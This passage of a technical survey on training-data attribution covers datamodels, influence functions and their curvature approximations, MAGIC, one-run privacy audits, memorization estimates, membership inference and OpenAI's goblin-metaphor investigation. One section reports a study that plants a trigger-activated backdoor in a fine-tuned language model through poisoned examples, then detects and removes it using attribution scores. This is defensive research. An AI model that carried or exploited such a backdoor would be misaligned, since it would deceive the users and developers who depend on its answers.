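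One remedy is a datamodel with terms for combinations. Adding −60z_Az_B to the rice datamodel, and refitting the other coefficients, makes it exact:

g = 10 + 60z_A + 60z_B − 60z_Az_B + 20z_C − 10z_D

But 50,000 examples have about 1.25 billion pairs, and far more larger combinations. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, use a formula that can represent some large combinations with few coefficients. They tested it on small networks that had to chain three relations to answer a query, with training data in 24 groups. Groups that taught the same relation could replace one another, while groups that taught different relations were useful only together.

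The linear datamodel did badly on this task, and doubling the number of training runs hardly helped. Its error, as a fraction of the variance in the outputs, was 0.687 after 512 runs and 0.669 after 1,024. The two compact datamodels reached 0.087 and 0.071 with 1,024 runs, though there were nearly 17 million possible subsets. When the researchers removed every group that taught one relation, which is the kind of removal that matters most, the typical error was 2.7 for the linear datamodel and 1.4 for the better compact one, which is still sizable.

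Heidari and colleagues designed that task to contain strong interactions. Compact datamodels improved less on linear ones when they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on facts about sports and music. The linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in the results on new subsets, and a single compact one explained 67%. On a task of sorting news articles by topic, the compact datamodels did best for some numbers of runs, but simpler ones did better overall. How badly additivity fails evidently depends on the data, and a researcher can't know without some retraining.

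### Datamodels for language models

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests attribution methods on language models while changing one property of the training text at a time. More redundancy made the methods less accurate, which is a problem when they are applied to web text, which is full of copies and paraphrases.

Cost is the more obvious obstacle. At the prices Tice and colleagues paid, 100 half-size pretraining runs of a model with 6.9 billion weights would cost about $1.75 million, and 100 runs are few for a dataset of millions of documents. Researchers have therefore used small models or grouped the data into a few dozen units, as Heidari and colleagues did. Others repeat only part of the training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) divides the training of a small model into four windows and repeats each window 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the text each time.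 The effects were small. In the first window, the standard deviation of the change in the model's error on held-out text was 0.08% of that error. In the third and fourth, it was about 1.1%. The effects shrank by a factor of 44 in absolute terms over the four windows, but the error shrank by a factor of about 600, so whether the later data mattered less or more depends on whether one measures the effects in absolute terms or relative to the error.

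Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DSDM*, used datamodels to choose pretraining data from about 217 million pieces of web text. They could not train on enough subsets to fit the coefficients by regression, so they estimated them from gradients. They then kept the text with the best estimated effect on a chosen task and trained models with 125 million weights on it. On four tasks, these models beat models trained on random text, while two common methods that pick text resembling the task sometimes did not. When they chose data for three tasks together, the resulting models did as well on a wide range of other tests as models trained on random text with twice the compute. Much of the text their method chose looked useless to a human reader, and some was close to nonsense.

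These results show that datamodel coefficients can usefully rank training data for language models, but the results are weaker evidence about any particular counterfactual claim. A developer who wants better data only needs most of the ranking to be right, and can check it by training one model. Someone who asks what would have happened without a given set of documents needs to know the size of the effect, and DSDM assumes that each piece of text has the same effect regardless of what else is in the dataset.

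A datamodel also can't predict the effect of a document that was in none of the runs, because its inputs record only which examples were present, not what they contained. The company with the insulting chat model could use a datamodel to estimate the effect of dropping its abusive threads, within the limits above. To estimate the effect of replacing them with transcripts of patient customer service, it would have to collect the transcripts, add them to the pool, and train on new subsets that include some of them.

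## Influence functions: estimating the effect of data without retraining

An influence function needs only one trained model, whereas fitting a datamodel takes hundreds or thousands of training runs. The influence function estimates how a behavior would change if a single training example counted slightly more or less, using gradients and the curvature of the training error at the trained weights. Hampel described the method in statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

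### Deriving the formula

Write w for the weights and eᵢ(w) for the model's error on training example i. Ideally, training finds the weights w* that minimize the average error over all N examples:

L(w) = (1/N) × [e₁(w) + e₂(w) + … + e_N(w)]

Now give example k a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes L(w) + ε × eₖ(w) instead. The minimum moves to new weights w(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

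∇L(w(ε)) + ε × ∇eₖ(w(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H × (dw/dε) + gₖ = 0, and therefore dw/dε = −H⁻¹gₖ

Here gₖ is the gradient of example k's error at w*, and H is the curvature of the average error there. Example k has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing it means setting ε to −1/N. If ∇f is the gradient of the behavior f with respect to the weights, the estimated effect of removing example k is

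change in f ≈ (1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹gₖ

The gradient gₖ gives the pull that example k exerted on the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives how the weights would move if that pull were removed, which is far in directions where the error rises slowly and only a little where it rises steeply. Multiplying by ∇f converts that movement into a change in behavior.

The derivation assumes that training reaches a minimum, that the error curves upward in every direction there (otherwise H has no usable inverse), and that removing the example moves the minimum only slightly. Using the result to predict retraining also assumes that a new run would end at the same minimum.

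### A check on five documents

Suppose a program predicts that a document of x pages takes wx minutes to read. If the document took y minutes, the program's error is ½(wx − y)². The training data are four one-page documents, which took 3, 2, 2 and 1 minutes, and one four-page document, which took 13. The best w is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 60/20 = 3 minutes per page. The curvature H is the average of x², which is 20/5 = 4.

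The document that took 1 minute has a gradient of x × (wx − y) = 1 × (3 − 1) = 2, so the formula predicts that removing it will raise w by (1/5) × 2/4 = 0.10. Refitting the program on the other four documents gives w = 59/19, a rise of 0.105. The predicted reading time for a ten-page document therefore rises by 1.05 minutes, compared with the formula's estimate of 1.0 minute.

The formula does much worse on the four-page document. Its gradient is 4 × (12 − 13) = −4, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.20, to 2.80. Refitting gives 8/4 = 2.00, a fall five times as large. The formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, which here is the sum of x², and the long document supplies 16 of its 20 units. Without that document, the error rises more slowly as w moves away from its best value, so w shifts further. In this model, the exact change equals the estimate divided by one minus the example's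 share of the curvature. A single document among millions rarely has a large share, but a big group of documents may.

### What fails in neural networks

Neural networks usually violate these assumptions. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the networks' error surfaces are often flat or curve downward in some directions, and that developers rarely train until the error stops falling. Suppose the reading program had two weights, u and v, and predicted (u + v) minutes per page. Every pair that adds up to 3 would give the same error, so the curvature along the line through those pairs would be zero and H would have no inverse.

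The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number γ to the curvature in every direction. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, point out that this is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the trained weights. In the one-weight reading program, setting γ to 1 lowers the estimate for the 1-minute document from 0.10 to 0.08.

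Damping makes the calculation possible, but it changes what is being estimated. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Bae and colleagues that, for neural networks, influence functions approximate the "proximal Bregman response function". Roughly, this function describes how the weights would move if one example's weight changed while penalties kept both the model's weights and its outputs on the training data close to what they were. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret a high score as a strong response by the trained model to that example, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without it would do. The estimate is closer to the cooking company's option of continuing to train its finished model than to fine-tuning the starting model again.

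### Influence functions and the average run

Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify influence functions without assuming a single minimum. They track how the weights in one training run would shift if example k counted slightly less. As in Zhang and colleagues' calculation for training stages, each update shrinks the shift by multiplying it by (1 − step size × H), and each batch that contains example k adds to it. Late in training, these two effects balance when H × shift = gₖ, so the shift settles at H⁻¹gₖ, the quantity in the influence function.

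They prove this under several conditions, including gradually decreasing step sizes and weights that settle at a local minimum. The result leaves out any shift along flat directions, which depends on the history of the run. In a test on a small dataset on concrete strength, the predictions from following the run and from the influence function reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the omitted part of the shift hardly mattered.

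The influence function uses the final weights and does not account for when each example arrived. In the rudeness model with one weight, the curvature is 1, so the formula gives the single abusive comment among 50 an effect of 0.018 to 0.020, depending on the final weight. The true effect was 0.1 if the comment came last and almost nothing if it came first. The estimate is therefore close to the average over runs, 0.02, but can be far off for the run that took place.

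Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this connection to predict a distribution of models. They train several models on the full data, shift each one by its own influence estimate, and treat the results as approximate samples of what retraining would produce. On a classifier of handwritten digits, they used this method to find training images whose removal would greatly change the spread among runs while barely changing the average, and retraining confirmed the predictions.

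The same work explains why influence functions had done badly in earlier tests against leave-one-out retraining. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of models, so the difference between two runs comes almost entirely from the seed. "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy," the researchers write, and they report that common attribution methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well when there are enough runs to make the change visible. If the true effects of single examples had a standard deviation one-tenth as large as the spread between seeds, even a perfect method would have a correlation of only 0.1 with the results of one retraining per example, but 0.71 with averages over 100 retrainings per example. A low score in a test with few retrainings is therefore weak evidence against a method, though a poor method would also score low.

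### Approximating the curvature

A model with a billion weights has a curvature table with 10¹⁸ entries, which would take about four million terabytes to store. Methods for large models differ mainly in how they avoid computing it.

Gradient similarity compares the gradient of the training example with the gradient of the query and leaves out the curvature. TrackStar, a 2025 method by Chang and colleagues, compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and estimates the curvature from how these lists vary across examples.

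K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) works on one layer at a time and ignores interactions between layers. In a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, the gradient for the weight from input i to output j is aᵢ × bⱼ, where aᵢ is the input and bⱼ is the gradient at the output. K-FAC approximates the curvature with averages of products of these gradients. It assumes that the a's and b's vary independently, so it needs only one table of average products for the a's and another for the b's. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the full curvature table would have about 348 billion entries, while the two smaller tables have about 1.2 million together.

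The independence assumption introduces an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose that a and b are both 1 on half of the examples and both 3 on the other half. The average of a² × b² is (1 + 81)/2 = 41, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of b² and gets 5 × 5 = 25. EK-FAC corrects part of the error by keeping the directions that K-FAC finds and using another pass over the data to measure the curvature along each of them. EK-FAC still covers only certain kinds of layer, as Kreer and colleagues note, and leaves out the attention and normalization layers of language models.

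Kreer and colleagues avoid the curvature table. They move the trained weights in many small random steps, with a penalty that keeps them near their trained values, and record the errors on the training example and on the query after each step. If the two errors tend to rise and fall together, the example supports the model's answer to the query. This method requires many evaluations of the data but works for any type of layer.

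TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights. It also averages over several trained models, so it estimates the average effect over training runs, as a datamodel does.

### Differentiating through the training run

An investigator who wants to know what happened in one particular run has to take that run's history into account. SOURCE, a 2024 method by Bae and colleagues, does this approximately by dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, does it exactly. It starts from the gradient of the behavior at the final weights and works backward through every update, recording how much each example in each batch contributed. For the rudeness model, MAGIC gives the abusive comment a score equal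 to its true effect, which is 0.1 if the comment came last, 0.09 if it came second to last, and so on.

MAGIC holds the seed, the data order and every other source of randomness fixed. It estimates the outcome of the replay described earlier, in which the company leaves gaps in the batches where the toxic threads were. It computes derivatives exactly, but it still predicts the effect of removing an example by extrapolating in a straight line from a small change in that example's weight.

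In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC against 300 models retrained with random parts of the data missing and everything else unchanged. They measured the LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.91 when 1% of the data was removed and 0.78 when 5% was removed, probably because the extrapolation gets worse as the change grows. For a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple children's stories, it was above 0.99 at both 1% and 5%. These scores are very high, but keeping the randomness in training fixed removes noise that lowers the LDS in most other tests, and the language model experiment covered only a short fine-tuning stage.

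The main obstacle is computing, since each query needs its own backward pass through training, which takes about as much computing as the training run. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass on a weighted mixture of many queries returns the same mixture of their scores, and a modest number of well-chosen mixtures is enough to estimate the scores for all the queries. With 500 queries and 100 passes, the better of their two methods by LDS reached 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the stories, about half of what MAGIC achieved with 500 passes. Their other method reproduced the CIFAR-10 scores more closely overall but had an LDS of only 0.34. Queries with large scores dominate the overall error, while the LDS counts every query equally.

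The table lists what the methods estimate.

| Method | Estimand | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | The effect of one extra training step on the example, starting from the finished model | One gradient per example |
| Influence function with K-FAC or EK-FAC | The response of the finished model, near its trained weights, to a small change in the example's weight | Gradients, and one or two passes over the data to fit the curvature |
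| TRAK | The average effect over many runs | Gradients from several trained models |
| SOURCE | The example's effect over the course of training, with the details of individual batches averaged out | Weights saved at several points in the run |
| MAGIC | The effect of a change in the example's weight in one recorded run | One backward pass through training per query |

### Exact effects with different rankings

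If two methods disagree about which training examples matter most, one may be inaccurate, or they may be estimating different quantities. Li and colleagues distinguished these possibilities using Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They chose a simple classifier whose error has a single minimum so that they could compute the effects accurately without approximations.

The first experiment changed the behavior being measured and kept the intervention and the training process fixed. Measuring the error on a query gave a different ranking of the training examples from measuring the classifier's raw score for the right category, or the gap between that score and the highest wrong one. The second experiment kept the behavior fixed and compared removing an example with giving it extra weight, and these rankings also differed. The third changed the training process. Taking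 five training steps gave nearly the same ranking as taking one, but letting the model settle at its new minimum, as an influence function assumes, gave a ranking almost uncorrelated with that from a single step. Gradient similarity, which estimates the effect of a single step, can therefore give a very different ranking from influence functions even if neither contains any error.

The researchers also measured approximation error by comparing each formula with the exact effect it was meant to estimate. The rankings agreed less as the change in weight, or the training step size, increased. The formula for the raw score stayed accurate at large step sizes because that score is a linear function of this classifier's weights. The same patterns appeared in a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10.

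These results make it hard to judge an attribution method by its agreement with another method, which researchers often have to do when retraining takes too much compute. A comparison with retrained models also has to use the kind of retraining the method assumes.

### Finding the relevant text for a language model

Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, using EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights. They examined the highest-scoring training documents by hand and, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, found that surface features of the text affected the scores more than meaning did, though the similarities became more abstract in larger models, as Ruis and colleagues also found in 2025. Reading the top documents cannot establish whether they caused the behavior, because a document can look relevant without having had any effect.

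Sindlinger and colleagues set up a test of attribution methods in which they knew which training sentences mattered. They used the paired models from their removal experiments, small GPT-2-type networks trained with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences had apparently made the difference on these questions, so a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

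The researchers scored about five million training sentences per test with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. For each question, they ranked the sentences by how much more each supported the correct answer than an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" over "The boy hurt herself". Their baseline was BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight.

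The three methods gave the removed sentences higher average scores than the rest in most combinations of construction, method and amount of data. The exceptions were gradient similarity on words such as "anymore", and both gradient similarity and K-FAC on reflexives such as "himself".

The top of the ranking was less reliable. With 5.6 billion tokens, for sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the best method's ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction. The figure was at most 51% for "anymore" and its relatives and for questions such as "Which girls ran?", and only 30% for reflexives. For facts it was at most 35% with the main text collection and 26% with Wikipedia. These rates are still far above chance. If 50 of five million sentences mention both Warsaw and Poland, ten sentences picked at random will almost never include one of them.

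K-FAC did best on all four constructions, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, since the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in a word like "himself". It matched the best attribution method on the questions and did worse on everything else. Its poor result on facts is partly due to the ranking method. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels out the shared words, so BM25 gives a high rank to any sentence that mentions France. It did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct answer alone.

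Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the target. For reflexives, they included sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", where a pronoun also has to match "the boy". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to their scoring, which divides each gradient by its size and so gives a lot of weight to a single name in a short text.

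The experiment shows that the removed sentences, as a group, helped the model learn the construction or fact. It does not show that the other sentences were ranked highly by mistake, because nobody retrained the models without them. With only one seed, some questions may also have passed the filter by chance, even though the removed sentences made no difference. Such questions would make every method look worse than it is.

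### Retraining without the highest-ranked text

Dai and colleagues tested whether those indirectly related sentences matter. They trained five models, each with 67 million weights, on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, and used EK-FAC to score every sentence for 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not directly contain it, then trained again with the same initial weights, data order and settings. As a control, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences that matched the high-scoring ones in length and word frequency.

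Removing the high-scoring sentences hurt accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other by a median of only 0.3. Removing 60,000 sentences selected by BM25 lowered accuracy less than removing the high-scoring ones, so shared vocabulary alone does not explain the result.

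For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of those instead hurt accuracy less than removing the high-scoring indirect sentences. This comparison may understate the effect of direct examples, because the researchers removed only a random sample of them, and the rest may have been enough to teach the same thing. Still, a sentence can evidently matter to a behavior without containing an example of it, so the share of direct examples in the top ten understates how well an influence function works.

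This is good evidence that EK-FAC can find a group of sentences that affects a behavior, but it does not test whether the scores predict the size of the effect. Dai and colleagues also trained for 40 passes over a small dataset, which brings a model closer to the minimum that the formula assumes than large-scale pretraining does. The biggest drops mostly came from phenomena the models had not learned well in the first place.

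Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) also used retraining as a check in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into about 10,000 harmless conversations and ranked them all with LESS, a method based on gradient similarity. Removing the 30 highest-ranked examples and retraining made the model safer. In a separate experiment on facts, removing the examples that attribution methods ranked highest changed the model's factual answers the most.

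Those experiments support using attribution to find harmful data, but simpler tools were sometimes better at it. The researchers made the search harder by adding conversations in which the assistant safely refuses a toxic request. On a model with 8 billion weights, the score of LESS fell from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect, because it mistook the refusals for unsafe examples. The score of Wildguard, a program built to recognize unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. But Wildguard judges whether a text is unsafe, while attribution estimates which examples made a model unsafe, and those aren't necessarily the ones that look worst.

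In a test on facts, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training data, such as Microsoft with Google, so that the text behind a model's false belief no longer shared its key words with the query. On the 8-billion-weight model, the 50 examples ranked highest by gradient similarity then included 63% of the relevant ones, compared with 31% for BM25. But comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, which requires no gradients, did as well as gradient similarity. No method was best on every task in the benchmark.

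### Choosing what to measure

Researchers usually apply influence functions to the model's error on a piece of text because the error's gradient is easy to compute. However, the error is often a poor stand-in for the behavior they want to explain. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that using the error turned up training examples related to generic concepts in the query, while using a measure based on the specific trait found the relevant examples more directly.

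Li and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on science questions. About a tenth of the examples planted a backdoor by teaching the model to give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. Other examples contained the same trigger in a harmless context, with correct answers. The fine-tuned model gave the planted answer to 80.9% of the prompts designed to activate the backdoor.

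The researchers looked for the poisoned examples with TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities at several points during training. When they ranked the data by its influence on the model's error over its whole response, 57% of the top twentieth was poisoned. When they ranked it by its influence on the model's score for the specific answer it gave, 95% was. They removed the top tenth of the second ranking and fine-tuned again, which reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 5% with little effect on other answers. With TRAK, only 27% of the top twentieth was poisoned when they used the answer's score, and using the whole response was no better than random selection.

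The answer's score is not always the better choice. In another experiment, some training examples had wrong answers and others had explanations that did not fit the question. Measuring the model's score for its answer worked well for finding the wrong answers, but measuring its error on the explanation worked better for finding the mismatched explanations. Averaging over the whole response dilutes the effect of a wrong answer, which may be a single token in a long text. Li and colleagues found that the best measure also depended on the attribution method, so a developer may need to try several measures and check the results by retraining.

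### Unlearning as a substitute for removing a group

Adding up influence scores can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of removing a large group of examples, for the same reasons that adding up datamodel coefficients can. Retraining without the group solves the problem but takes one training run per group, and more runs to average out chance variation. Murata and colleagues' method for image generators, GUDA, uses machine unlearning instead of retraining to save compute.

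GUDA starts from the model trained on all the images and makes a separate copy for each group, such as one artistic style. It then fine-tunes each copy to unlearn its group. One part of the training objective redirects the copy's handling of the group's images toward the remaining images, and the other keeps its predictions on the remaining images close to the original model's. To measure how much a group contributed to a generated picture, GUDA compares a standard lower bound on the probability that the original model and the group's copy each assign to that picture. A large drop from the original to the copy means that the group mattered. The same copies can be used for every new picture.

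On CIFAR-10, GUDA was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group. Murata and colleagues compared its results with those of models they had retrained, and report that it identified the groups with the largest contributions more reliably than methods based on image similarity, gradients or unlearning single images.

The approach depends on the unlearned copy behaving like a model trained without the group. Fine-tuning the full model may leave traces of the group or damage related abilities that the remaining images would have taught, so each new kind of model needs its own comparison with retraining. Even when the copy is accurate, the lower bound can be looser for one model than for the other. The researchers found that this had little effect on which group ranked first, but that it can distort the order of lower-ranked groups.

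## Evidence from a single training run and from developers' investigations

A company that can afford only one training run can still build an experiment into it by randomly leaving out some of the many training examples. The omitted examples then serve as a comparison group for the included ones.

### Flipping coins inside one run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, used this idea to test differential privacy, a guarantee that no one person's data changes the result of training by much. In its simplest form, the guarantee holds at level ε if adding or removing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. It therefore limits counterfactual differences in training. At ε = 0, no single example can affect the result, and at ε = 4, one example can make some outcome about 55 times more likely. Auditors used to check such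 a guarantee by training hundreds of models with and without a chosen example.

Steinke and colleagues train one model. For each of a number of test examples, called canaries, they flip a fair coin to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, an auditor who has not seen the coin flips scores each canary, for example by the probability the model assigns to it. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and may decline to guess about the rest.

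Before the auditor looks at the model, the odds that each canary was in the data are one to one. If the guarantee holds, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). Suppose he makes 200 guesses and gets 170 right. Random guessing would get about 100 right and would almost never reach 170. A procedure with an ε of 1.4 could make each guess right about 80% of the time, but would reach 170 in only about 5% of audits. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.4.

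Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier that was trained on CIFAR-10 with a method that provably keeps ε at or below 4. With access to the weights throughout training, they showed that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than 5%.

The coin flips are independent of what the canaries contain, so the two groups differ systematically only in whether the model trained on them. Both groups are also tested on the same finished model, so the random seed cannot favor one of them. This is a large advantage over comparing two models.

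But the design works only because each canary has its own outcome, the model's score on that canary. The engineer with the insulting chat model could flip a coin to decide whether to include each of her 100,000 abusive threads, but the run would still give her a single measurement of politeness. To learn how the threads affect politeness, she would need many runs with different random subsets, which is how researchers fit a datamodel.

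The canaries can also interfere with one another, since they all change the same weights. According to *UniAud* (2025), one-run audits detect less as the number of canaries grows, and similarities among the canaries weaken the audits further. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant in which the researchers sort the canaries into sets and train on one randomly chosen member of each, which the auditor then has to identify. In a set of ten, a blind guess is right only 10% of the time, so each correct answer is stronger evidence than it would be if a blind guess had a 50% chance of being right.

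### Using the time at which text arrives

Pretraining usually goes through its data once, so each text enters the run at a known step. A developer who saved the weights along the way can check how well the model predicted a text before and after training on it. The improvement overstates the effect of training on that text, because the model is getting better at predicting all text. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, correct for this with difference-in-differences, a method economists use to study, for example, a law that one region adopts and its neighbor does not.

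Let Y be the average log-probability that the model gives to a group of texts. The batch that arrives at step g is the treated group, and held-out texts, which the model never trains on, are the untreated group. The estimated memorization of the batch at a later step c is

(Y of the batch at c − Y of the batch at g − 1) − (Y of the held-out texts at c − Y of the held-out texts at g − 1)

The table gives an invented example.

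| | Just before training on the batch | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the batch | −210 | −190 | +20 |
| Held-out texts | −230 | −220 | +10 |

The estimate is 20 − 10 = 10, which means that training on the batch made a typical text in it about 22,000 times more probable (e¹⁰). Comparing the two groups only at the later step would give 30, because the batch happened to contain easier text.

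The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the batch's average would have changed by as much as the average of the held-out texts. If the batch was mostly computer code and the model was improving especially fast on code, the batch might have gained 17 anyway, and the true effect would be 3. The assumption can still hold if one group is harder than the other, which matters because developers often remove duplicates from the training text but not from the held-out text. The method also assumes that the batch has no effect before the model trains on it. This can fail in economics, where people prepare for a law they expect, but a model can't respond to a batch it has not reached.

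Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, using the versions that the developers had trained on deduplicated data. They measured the models' predictions on 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in the first pass through the data. Because the saved weights were 1,000 steps apart, the researchers treated all the training data between two saved points as one batch.

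Larger models memorized more and retained it for longer, and the smallest showed no lasting memorization. The immediate effect of a batch was strongest early in training and roughly followed the step size. By the end of the pass, many batches had left no detectable trace, and the most recent batches had left the largest traces. In the toy model of rudeness, an abusive comment likewise mattered most if it came last. The overall pattern in the 12-billion-weight model could also be predicted from a model with 410 million weights.

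These estimates describe the models the developers actually trained, with the data order they used, whereas retraining on random subsets gives an average over possible runs. They apply to the average text in a batch, not to any one document. They also measure only how well the model predicts the texts it trained on, so they can't show, for example, whether abusive threads made a chat model rude. If a batch of recipes taught the model something general about cooking, it would get better at predicting held-out recipes too, and the subtraction would remove some of that gain.

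### Proving that a model trained on a text

Both designs require access to the training run or its saved weights. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her book usually has neither. She can measure the probability the finished model assigns to her sentences and argue that it is suspiciously high. Researchers call this test membership inference.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this kind of test cannot convince a court. A convincing test needs a known false positive rate, which is the chance of a positive result for a company that had not used the book. In the notation of the first section, that rate is E[f(A(S′))], where S′ is the training data without the book and f is 1 if the test is positive and 0 if it is negative. To estimate it, the novelist would have to train models on S′. She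 doesn't know the rest of the dataset or the training procedure, and she could not pay for the runs. The finished weights alone may not establish whether the company used the book, as the forged training logs showed.

Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from texts that the model can't have trained on, such as articles published after the company finished collecting data. But newer articles differ from older ones in other ways. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical program whose output doesn't depend on its training data. If the known training texts are books from before 2020 and the comparison texts are books from after 2023, an auditor could tell the two groups apart by vocabulary alone and might wrongly conclude that the program had leaked its data.

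Their remedy uses the propensity score, the probability that a text with given features belongs to the training group. If a book's vocabulary alone makes it 95% likely to be in that group, the odds are already 19 to 1 before anyone tests the model, so the auditor should count only what the model adds to those odds. The corrected test keeps its statistical power only when the two groups overlap enough. It still detected some leakage on CIFAR-10 and on GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text, with artificially generated examples as the comparison group. But the auditor has to start with texts known to be in the training data. The method measures how much a model reveals about those texts, so it cannot determine whether the novelist's book was one of them.

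The false positive rate depends on how well possible models trained without a text would predict it. Comparison texts, even perfectly matched ones, cannot measure this because they only show how well one model predicts other texts. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which half of all models trained without a certain book would happen to predict it well, but none would predict the comparison books well. Checking the comparison books would suggest a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate is 50%.

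A publisher might instead compare the published text with alternatives she could equally well have published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, with Leo Osborne as likely as Harry Potter. A company then removes every excerpt of the books from its data and trains a model on the rest. The model will still give a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because it has trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about him. For a fair comparison, somebody would have to rewrite all of those pages to be about Leo Osborne and train again.

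Even without this ripple effect, the tests often flag texts or images that merely resemble something in the training data (Rezaei and Liu, 2022, *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*). A company accused in court could discredit the test by demonstrating this.

The owner of a text can avoid this problem by adding something random to it before publishing. Suppose a newspaper hides a random nine-digit number in the code of each article's web page. Later, it measures the probability that the model assigns to the real number and to 999 other random numbers. If the model did not train on the article, the real number is one of 1,000 that the newspaper might have drawn, so it is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it ranks in the top ten is therefore 1%. In general, if X is the set of candidates, the chance of ranking in the top k is at most k / |X|.

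This argument needs no second model, because it averages over the newspaper's random draw rather than the company's possible training runs. The number must be meaningless to readers, so that nobody quotes it or writes about it. The test can also miss a real case, for instance if the company's software strips hidden text from web pages.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof, one of which uses watermarked text. A writer can watermark text by using a secret key to slightly favor certain words. The researchers describe a passage with 28 favored words or word pieces, where ordinary writing would have about nine. This would happen by chance about 7 times in 10¹⁴. A model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the preference, and tests have detected them even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

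The other kind of proof is getting the model to recite a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. A rough bound on the false positive rate is the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Nobody can count the plausible continuations, and the bound treats them all as equally likely, but the rate is surely tiny for a passage of several unusual sentences.

### The goblin investigation

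A developer knows what went into training and wants to know which part caused a behavior. OpenAI's account of its models' goblin metaphors resembles a medical case report, which describes one patient in detail without a comparison group. The company attributed the metaphors to a reward signal in reinforcement learning. It reached that conclusion in several steps, which rule out different explanations.

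After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. When it rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI staff found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which adds a prompt asking for playful language. These users received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI reasoned that a trend in internet language would have spread more evenly. But the prompt alone could have produced this pattern, with no contribution from training, and so could Nerdy users asking more often about fantasy games.

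The staff then looked at reinforcement learning. They compared the rewards for answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favoring the answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is evidence that training pushed the model toward the habit, which a prompt cannot do.

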